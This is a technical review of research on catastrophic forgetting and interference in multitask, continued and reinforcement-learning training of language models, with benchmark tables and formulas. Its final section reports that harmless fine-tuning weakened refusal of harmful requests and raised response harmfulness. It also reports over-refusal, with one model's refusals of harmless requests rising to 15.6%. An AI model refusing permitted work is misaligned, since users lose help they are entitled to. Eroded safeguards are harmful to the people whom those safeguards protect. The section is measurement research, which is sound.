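### MERIT against ordinary mixing

Choi and Kim fine-tuned one model on 136 tasks that involve images and another on 66 text-only tasks. Both have about 3 billion weights. The scores are averages over eight benchmarks for each model.

| Training | Images and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.7 | 56.7 |
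| Joint, one epoch | 54.3 | 57.6 |
| Joint, two epochs | 54.7 | 58.3 |
| Average of two joint runs | 55.4 | 57.7 |
| Four random groups, averaged | 54.4 | 58.3 |
| MERIT, four groups | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Eight random groups, averaged | 54.5 | – |
| MERIT, eight groups | 57.0 | – |

On the image tasks, with all five random seeds, the eight-group version of MERIT beat one epoch of joint training. It also beat eight random groups by 2.5 points, so the choice of groups mattered. On text alone, MERIT did no better than random groups.

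Two of the eight image benchmarks account for about four-fifths of MERIT's 2.7-point gain over joint training. One tests reading text in images, and the other, LLaVA-Wild, consists of open questions about images. Joint training lowered the LLaVA-Wild score from 53.2 to 41.9 because the model began to give very short answers, while MERIT scored 52.0. MERIT's gain on this benchmark therefore comes from avoiding forgetting, since fine-tuning on many short-answer tasks damaged an ability the model already had and MERIT mostly preserved it. Staying close to the starting weights can't fully explain this, because using eight random groups gave a score of only 42.2.

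The advantage was smaller in a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 1.6 million examples from 176 sources. MERIT scored higher than joint training with all three seeds, but by an average of only 0.3 points. In a single run from a stronger starting model, MERIT averaged 61.5 and joint training 60.9. The difference came entirely from the LLaVA-Wild benchmark, where MERIT scored 66.2 and joint training 50.2. On the other seven benchmarks, joint training averaged 62.4 and MERIT 60.8. MERIT is therefore worth trying when joint fine-tuning damages an ability that the model already has, or when the available machines can't exchange gradients quickly, but these results don't support it as a general replacement for joint training.

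### Agents trained in several environments

The third kind of mixture consists of environments, such as puzzles and games, in which a model acts and learns from rewards. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, built two versions of each of six environments. The versions differ only in whether the model sees an image of the board or table (multimodal) or reads a description of it (text). The researchers trained a model with 4 billion weights on each environment separately and on all six together.

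| Environment | Text: alone | Text: mixed | Multimodal: alone | Multimodal: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition tables | 37.5 | 36.1 | 27.8 | 26.1 |
| Small sudokus | 82.1 | 80.2 | 72.9 | 59.1 |
| Counting rectangles | 61.0 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 51.5 |
| Rotating a matrix | 92.0 | 93.3 | 45.0 | 42.5 |
| Reading a matrix in a spiral | 93.7 | 94.9 | 43.5 | 40.8 |
| Noughts and crosses | 55.8 | 52.6 | 45.1 | 39.3 |
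| Average accuracy (%) | 70.4 | 69.5 | 48.4 | 43.2 |

Compared with separate training, mixed training lowered average accuracy by 1.3% in the text version and 10.7% in the multimodal version. Sudoku accounts for almost half of the multimodal loss, but without Sudoku the drop would still be about 8%. The rules are the same in both versions, so conflicting rules can't explain the difference.

Zhu and colleagues propose gradient conflict as the explanation. They computed gradients from ten batches per environment and compared their directions using cosine similarity. Most of the similarities were moderate in the text version, but they were more extreme in the multimodal version, where several were strongly negative.

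A simpler explanation may be that the mixed runs had too little data for each environment. Every run used 7,680 training samples in total, so if the mixed runs divided them evenly, each environment got 1,280, a sixth of what its baseline had. That may be enough to learn a puzzle from text, but not enough to also learn to read the board from an image. Giving the mixed runs six times as many samples would show how much of the drop is due to interference.

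Zhu and colleagues made a similar check in a larger experiment, using 256 samples per environment regardless of the number of environments. Success on the 20 environments included in every training set peaked at 66.3% when training on 40 environments and fell to 42.1% when training on 160. Fewer samples per environment can't explain that decline.

### Is gradient conflict the cause?

In all three cases, which datasets are trained together matters more than how many there are. Related languages help each other, and MERIT's groups gave better results than random ones on the image tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that training on 30 well-chosen environments gave better results on unseen environments than training on all 170 available, even when the larger set had over five times as much data. The harm falls mostly on particular languages, long answers or visual sudokus. There is strong evidence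 that more capacity helps only for languages. MERIT's smaller advantage at 7 billion weights is consistent with capacity helping, but the data and starting model changed too.

Gradient conflict is a less well supported explanation. Longpre and colleagues did not measure gradients, and they found that transfer between Chinese and Farsi differs by direction. This difference is hard to explain by the cosine between the two languages' gradients alone, because the cosine is the same in both directions.

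In the environment study, using images changed both the gradients and how much mixing hurt performance, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. The cosine similarities between gradients changed even though the tasks stayed the same, which is consistent with Zhang and Cheng's warning about comparing gradients from datasets that share no inputs.

Two experiments go beyond correlation by using gradients to group datasets or select environments. The first compares MERIT's groups with random ones. However, Choi and Kim also found that tasks of the same type have similar gradients, so grouping the datasets by type or answer length might have worked as well. In the second, Zhu and colleagues removed the penalty on negative cosines from their method for selecting environments, and the average relative gain on unseen environments fell from 40.3% to 2.8%. But without the penalty, the method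 chose 34 environments instead of 30, so the two sets may have differed in other ways.

*Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) had already called the relationship between gradient conflict and negative transfer poorly understood. *ForkMerge*, like Mueller and colleagues, found no strong link between the two. In its experiments, negative transfer was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely, and the weight given to the second task had a large effect. The most direct test is to remove the conflict during training. PCGrad roughly does this, and in translation it did no better than well-chosen fixed task weights.

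## Language models that are trained further

Many people start from a language model that someone else has trained. In continued pre-training, they give it more plain text, often in a language or subject it handles badly. In fine-tuning, they give it a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Both are sequential training, so they can cause forgetting. Few developers release their original training text, so the first practical question is whether any of it, or a reasonable substitute, is available.

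### A little old data

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, measured how far a small amount of replay goes. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on text from 12 domains, in 1,500 runs. For each run, they took the model at its lowest validation loss on the new text and recorded how much its loss on the original web text had risen. One formula fits the results:

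$$L_{\text{after}}=L_{\text{before}}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\bigl((1+Bp)\,N\bigr)^{\alpha}}+E .$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of different tokens in the new data, and $p$ is the share of training examples drawn from the old data. The other five letters are constants fitted separately for each domain. Forgetting shrinks with model size and grows with the amount of new data, because with more data training runs for longer before the model starts to overfit. In the formula, replaying old data has the same effect as using a larger model, since it multiplies $N$ by $1+Bp$.

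The constants for computer code from GitHub are $A=85$, $B=1{,}512$, $\alpha=0.61$, $\beta=0.33$ and $E=0.05$. For a model with 109 million weights and 3 million tokens of new code, $D^\beta$ is about 137 and $N^\alpha$ is about 80,000. Without replay, the middle term is $85\times137/80{,}000\approx0.146$ and the loss rises by 0.196. With 1% old data, $1+Bp$ is 16.1, so the middle term shrinks by a factor of $16.1^{0.61}\approx5.5$, to 0.027, and the loss rises by 0.077. The table gives the predicted rise for this case and two others.

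| Old data in the mixture | 109M weights, 3M new tokens | 109M weights, 30M new tokens | 1.27B weights, 3M new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.196 | 0.362 | 0.083 |
| 0.1% | 0.133 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| 1% | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| 5% | 0.060 | 0.072 | 0.052 |

A rise of 0.196 means that the model's probability for the correct next token is about 18% lower on geometric average, and a rise of 0.077 means it is about 7% lower. Most of the rise that remains at 1% is the constant $E$, which replay can't remove. Bethune and colleagues attribute $E$ to the learning rate. Pretraining ends with very small steps, and fine-tuning at a higher constant rate undoes some of their benefit, even when all the data is old.

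The benefit of replay depends on the domain. $B$ is 9,135 for mathematics problems, which look very different from web text, and 287 for Wikipedia. At $p=1\%$, the middle term therefore shrinks by a factor of about 28 for mathematics but only about 2 for Wikipedia, where there was less forgetting without replay.

In one run, one percent came to about 600,000 old tokens, and including them hardly changed the loss on the new text. But the old text should be varied. When Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a lot of new text with only a small pool of old tokens, they repeated the pool many times and the model overfitted it.

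The formula's average error is 0.49% of the whole loss, not of the rise in loss. If the loss is about 3, the error is about 0.015, or a fifth of the 0.077 rise predicted above. The formula is accurate enough to choose between no replay and 1% replay, but not between 1% and 2%.

### Deciding what to replay

With a long sequence of datasets, one can also choose which old examples to replay and when. Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, borrow the idea of spaced repetition from research on human memory. Each stored example has a memory strength $m$, which starts at 1 and decays:

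$$m_{t+1}=m_t\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{a+\gamma\,\phi(\ell_t)}{S_t}\right).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the example's recent loss, $S_t$ is its stability, $\phi$ is an increasing function, and $a$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Replaying an example resets $m$ to 1 and usually raises $S$, so $m$ then decays more slowly.

Suppose the numerator is 0.2. After five steps, an example with $S=1$ has a strength $m$ of 0.37, and one with $S=2$ has a strength of 0.61. MSSR draws examples with probability proportional to $m^{-\zeta}$, so with $\zeta=1$ it picks the first example 1.6 times as often as the second. It also gradually lowers the share of old data and lengthens the gaps between replay sessions, which grew from 1 to 2, 4, 7 and 15 in one test.

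Lu and colleagues trained three models on 11 tasks in sequence, from news classification to competition mathematics. These are the average final scores over all the tasks.

| Model | No replay | Replay at fixed intervals | MSSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 63.0 | 65.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3 | 70.6 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 68.6 | 72.1 |

MSSR took only about 5% longer than fixed replay. On a sequence of three tasks, it scored 1.4 to 1.7 points higher.

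The supporting experiments are less convincing. *MSSR* reports its comparison of replay intervals twice, with different numbers. In one version, lengthening the intervals cuts forgetting from 4.8 to 2.4 points. In the other, "forgetting" rises from 0 to 4.5, apparently because that column lists the gain in accuracy over fixed intervals. Fixed replay is simpler to start with, and MSSR is worth testing when the sequence is long.

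### Benchmark questions in place of the old data

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) normally computes its Fisher values on the old data. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, instead computed them on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using the correct answers (the empirical Fisher). They continued training a version of Gemma2 with 2 billion weights on a tenth of a large collection of Lithuanian web text, then tested it on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, in English and Lithuanian.

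They tried penalty strengths $\lambda$ of 0, $10^2$, $10^3$, $10^6$, $10^9$ and $10^{12}$:

- Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply, often to below the original model's level. The model lost much of its ability to solve school mathematics problems, which the Lithuanian web text doesn't contain.
- With a suitable penalty, English accuracy held up on all seven benchmarks, and the model's predictions of English text also stayed close to the original's. Lithuanian accuracy improved on five of the seven. The exceptions were Belebele, a reading test, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.
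- The model kept its mathematics only when $\lambda$ was above $10^6$.
- From about $10^9$ upwards, its Lithuanian answers became less fluent, and at $10^{12}$ it hardly changed at all.

The best compromise therefore probably lies between $10^6$ and $10^9$, a range in which they tested no values.

MMLU is an imperfect substitute for the original data. The Fisher values are high only for weights that affect answers to English exam questions, so weights that matter mainly for other skills, such as programming or a third language, would get little protection. The MMLU score is also a biased test of retention, because the penalty was built from MMLU questions. It is reassuring that mathematics and general English survived too.

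The experiment doesn't show that the MMLU Fisher values were necessary, because Šliogeris and colleagues didn't compare EWC with any other method, such as an equal penalty on every weight. Their learning rate of 0.0002 was also fairly high for training all the weights, which may be why training without EWC lowered even some Lithuanian scores. A lower rate might have prevented part of the damage without any penalty.

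### Smaller steps when the loss is high

Two methods from 2026 need no old data at all and change only the optimiser. FINCH, which Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, lowers the learning rate when the training loss is high. It rests on a bound for how much one step of plain gradient descent can raise the old loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\le C_1\,\eta\sqrt{L}+C_2\,\eta^2L ,$$

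where $L$ is the loss on the current batch and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The gradient can be no larger than a multiple of $\sqrt L$, so a high loss allows a large and possibly damaging step. FINCH keeps the first term constant by setting

$$\eta=\min\!\left(\frac{\eta_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\bar L+\varepsilon}},\;\eta_{\max}\right),$$

where $\bar L$ is a running average of the loss and $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. At a loss of 4, the learning rate is half of $\eta_{\text{base}}$. At a loss of 0.25 it is twice $\eta_{\text{base}}$, unless it reaches the cap.

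In the main test, two models were taught facts about 200 invented authors. The table gives accuracy on the new facts and the average change, in points, on four general benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B: new facts | Qwen3-4B: general change | Llama-3-8B: new facts | Llama-3-8B: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
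| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Equal penalty on every weight | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Over both models and three kinds of task, FINCH reduced the total general losses by more than 90%, from 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning to 3.9. In these totals, gains on some tests offset losses on others. For example, with FINCH, Llama lost 4.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but gained 2.2 on a similar test. FINCH also reduced Qwen's drop on TruthfulQA from 13.9 points to 2.6, but the model still became noticeably worse at judging how confident to be in its answers.

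The theory doesn't fully explain these results. Prashant and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by its usual size, so the steps don't grow with the gradient as they do in plain gradient descent. The argument for the square root therefore doesn't apply directly. FINCH may work mainly because it starts slowly, while the loss is highest. Comparing it with a fixed schedule of the same shape would show whether FINCH needs to track the loss.

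The comparison may also exaggerate the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, because Prashant and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its accuracy on the new task, without regard to forgetting. Even so, the method takes almost no effort to try.

### Tokens that the new text leaves out

The other change to the optimiser targets the output layer. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting there to tokens that rarely occur in the new text.

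The output layer stores one vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The model multiplies this vector by its current features $h$ to get the token's score, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_t$. If the correct next token is $y$, the gradient for $w_t$ is

$$\bigl(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y]\bigr)\,h ,$$

where the bracket $\mathbf 1[t=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. In Korean text, the English word "because" is almost never correct. Its gradient is therefore $p_t h$ nearly every time, and each training step lowers its score a little. Nothing pushes the score back up.

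These gradients are tiny, but the Adam optimiser enlarges them. It changes each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient and $\hat v$ of its square. If the gradient is always $5\times10^{-8}$, then $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ both equal $5\times10^{-8}$. With the usual $\epsilon=10^{-8}$, the weight moves by $0.83\eta$, nearly a full step. After thousands of such steps the vectors for English words have drifted a long way, and the model gives those words too little probability in English text.

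Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output layer only. The same weight then moves by $0.0005\eta$, while a weight with a gradient of $10^{-4}$ still moves by $0.5\eta$. They tested this by training models on 40 million tokens of Korean and measuring the average rise in loss on English text and code.

| Model | Usual $\epsilon$ | Raised $\epsilon$ | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
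| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

Across the seven stable settings, the reduction was 39–68%, and the models learned Korean about as well as before. The method failed on an eighth model, the smallest, which collapsed at its best learning rate. Results also varied in a longer test of Pythia-410M, one of the seven. With two of six random seeds, the method had little benefit and the model learned less Korean.

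Experiments that froze some of the weights during training support this explanation. In five models, freezing the output weights with the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31–51%. Freezing weights with equally small gradients in the input layer or the body of the network reduced it by less than 3%. The body has far fewer such weights, but freezing the same number of weights there as in the output layer still reduced forgetting by at most 12%.

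Raising $\epsilon$ is useful only when much of the old vocabulary is rare in the new text, which one can check before training by counting tokens. Han and colleagues calculate the share of positions in the old text whose correct token occurs fewer than 1,000 times in the new text. For the Pythia models, this share was 34% when the new text was mathematics, 56% when it was code and 63% when it was Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. When they fine-tuned models on English instructions instead, raising $\epsilon$ removed only 6–15% of the forgetting.

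Replay combines well with this change. On Korean, replaying 1% old data removed 28% of the forgetting in Qwen and 38% in OLMo, and using both methods removed 80% and 74%. Replay alone removed much less forgetting than Bethune and colleagues' formula predicts for code or mathematics. A new language that shares few tokens with the old text may need more replay.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

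The training method also affects forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with a model of 3 billion weights. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. Scores on older benchmarks hardly changed when the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell sharply when it reached high scores on that task through supervised fine-tuning. The same pattern appeared in a model that controls a simulated robot.

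They explain the difference by how far the model's answers move from the original model's. They measure this with the KL divergence, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} ,$$

where $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to answer $y$. It is zero if the two models behave identically on the new task.

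A task often has several correct answers, and reinforcement learning favours those the model already tends to give. Suppose the original model gives correct answer A with probability 0.4, correct answer B with probability 0.1, and wrong answers otherwise. Rewarding both correct answers equally and removing the wrong ones leads to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, the closest distribution to the original that is always right. Supervised training on examples that always use B would push the model to give B every time, a distribution much further from the original.

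Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this for rewards of 0 or 1, under simplifying conditions. The proof uses the KL divergence with $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ swapped.

To test the explanation, they trained a small network to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even image. The network had earlier learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of that it forgot. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight changes accounted for 34%, or 58% when weighted by the Fisher information as in EWC. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

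Two further tests suggest that forgetting depends on the answers a model trains on rather than on the algorithm. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised learning to train the small network on the correct labels closest to its original outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, training the model only on its own correct answers worked about as well as GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that also penalises wrong answers. If a program can check the answers, training on only the correct ones is a simple way to reduce forgetting.

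### Is closeness the whole explanation?

Closeness to the original model is a weaker predictor of forgetting in some other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but across its models and datasets the correlation between forgetting and KL divergence from the original model was only 0.52.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied a model with 3 billion weights that had learned to answer science questions. They identified its circuit, the set of attention heads that produces the answers. After reinforcement learning, the circuit kept about 68% of its original heads, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its older skills than the supervised model, even though its KL divergence from the original model was larger.

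This casts doubt on Shenfeld and colleagues' rule but does not refute it. The rule concerns KL divergence on the new task, whereas Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured it on older tasks. They used chemistry questions to find the circuits, so the surviving heads may not be the ones behind the older skills. They also started reinforcement learning from the supervised model, not the original, so they compared supervised training alone with supervised training followed by reinforcement learning.

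Researchers also don't agree on why moving away from the original model on a new task should damage old skills. KL divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign, particularly because measuring it requires no old data, but it can't replace tests of the old skills.

### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score answers, but often only example answers are available. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question and an example answer, while the student's contains only the question. As in reinforcement learning, the student trains on its own answers, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's.

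This works if the teacher answers well and stays close to the original model. On the tool-use task, a model with 7 billion weights solved 42% of problems without an example and 100% with one. With the example, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers then trained one model on three skills in sequence. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill while learning the next, but with supervised fine-tuning, each skill declined as soon as training on the next one began. In a separate test on news from 2025, the model trained with self-distillation answered 89% of direct questions completely correctly, compared with 80% for the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, self-distillation scored 98% and supervised fine-tuning 80%.

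Self-distillation also has costs:

- It took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long.
- It needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On chemistry questions it beat supervised fine-tuning by seven points with 14 billion weights and four with 7 billion, but did worse with 3 billion.
- The student sometimes picks up the teacher's habits, such as starting with "Based on the text..." when there is no text.
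- It struggles to change a model's style of answering completely, for instance to make it reason step by step.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a related method, SDPO, balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO on a programming task. Supervised training on the teacher's successful answers learned less and forgot more, which again favours training on the student's own answers. But *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) questions whether self-distillation is reliable enough for models that must keep learning new tasks.

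### Does LoRA forget less?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) usually reduces forgetting when a model is trained on several tasks in turn, but often because the model learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, a small language model, on a sequence of tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9 points when all the weights were trained and 0.6 points with LoRA, but final average accuracy was higher with full training (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%).

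The study reports forgetting for three earlier tasks. If one more task followed them, these figures imply that accuracy just after learning each task averaged about 79% with full training and 60% with LoRA, so LoRA had less to forget.

In larger models, LoRA's results depend on the settings. In Prashant and colleagues' test with invented authors, LoRA learned the new facts almost as well as full fine-tuning, but general scores still fell by 7.4 points for Qwen and 5.3 for Llama. In Han and colleagues' Korean test, LoRA reduced forgetting by 12% and learning by 27%. Much of the reduction in forgetting came from leaving the output layer frozen, as is normal with LoRA. When they trained the output layer at LoRA's higher learning rate, forgetting rose 23-fold, and raising $\epsilon$ for that layer removed 91% of it.

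*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds an EWC-like penalty to the LoRA weights. In the paper's language-model test, this penalty gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting than the methods it was compared with.

### Repairing a model after training

Some damage can be reversed after training. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) presents a method that needs only the weights from before and after fine-tuning. It treats the change in each weight matrix as a few strong patterns that carry the new skill, plus random noise from training on small batches. Removing the noise should restore old skills without erasing the new one.

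Their method, DG-Hard, works on one matrix at a time:

1. Subtract the original matrix from the fine-tuned one.
2. Split the difference into simple patterns with a singular value decomposition, which gives each pattern a strength called its singular value.
3. Discard every pattern below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is about 2.86 times the median strength.
4. Add the remaining patterns back to the original matrix.

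If the strengths were 10, 5, 1.2, 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the median would be 1 and the method would keep only the first two patterns. The threshold comes from a theorem on the best way to recover a few strong patterns from random noise, so it doesn't need tuning.

Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three points. The table compares DG-Hard with WiSE-FT, which averages the original and fine-tuned weights, and FAPM, which undoes most of the individual weight changes.

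| Repair | Lost skills recovered | Unplanned gains kept | New-task score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| WiSE-FT | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| FAPM | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

The worst damage came from training a Qwen model on medical questions, which lowered its score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. DG-Hard recovered 88% of that loss, bringing the score to about 82%, and WiSE-FT recovered 92%. A drop this large probably reflects a change in how the model answers more than a loss of arithmetic ability, which may be why it was so easy to reverse.

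DG-Hard had a higher combined score for new and old skills than WiSE-FT on six of the seven Qwen tasks and tied on the other. On Llama, WiSE-FT scored higher on four tasks, DG-Hard scored higher on one, and they tied on two. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights, is simpler, so it makes sense to compare both on validation data.

Repair doesn't always work. Han and colleagues trained a model on Korean, then tried to remove the shared drift from the output vectors of missing tokens, but this reversed less than 5% of the forgetting. They found that other changes in the same layer had partly compensated for the drift, so removing it alone left the model no better. Their repairs were different from DG-Hard, which hasn't been tested on a new language. Saving the original weights makes later repair possible, but preventing forgetting during training is safer.

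### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Developers train most chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can weaken this behavior too. Abro and Tahir measured how often their models refused harmful requests before fine-tuning, after it, and after repair with DG-Hard. The fine-tuning data consisted of common-sense puzzles, questions about Wikipedia passages and medical questions, none of which were meant to affect safety.

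| Model and new data | Original (% refused) | Fine-tuned (% refused) | Repaired (% refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, common sense | 96.0 | 81.0 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Wikipedia | 97.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, medicine | 95.0 | 99.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, common sense | 88.0 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Wikipedia | 87.5 | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | 87.5 | 79.0 | 84.0 |

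Refusals fell in four of the six cases, by up to 15 points. The repair reversed more than half of the drop each time without using any safety data. It was less successful at reducing the average harmfulness of responses to forbidden requests. Training Llama on the common-sense puzzles raised that average from 0.048 to 0.140, and the repair lowered it only to 0.093.

A higher refusal rate isn't necessarily an improvement. After training on the Wikipedia questions, the Qwen model refused every harmful request, but its refusal rate for harmless ones also rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. The repair lowered that rate to 4.0%. On the medical questions, the repaired Qwen model refused fewer harmful requests than the original had. Anyone who fine-tunes a chat model should therefore test both kinds of refusal before and after training, and again after any repair.
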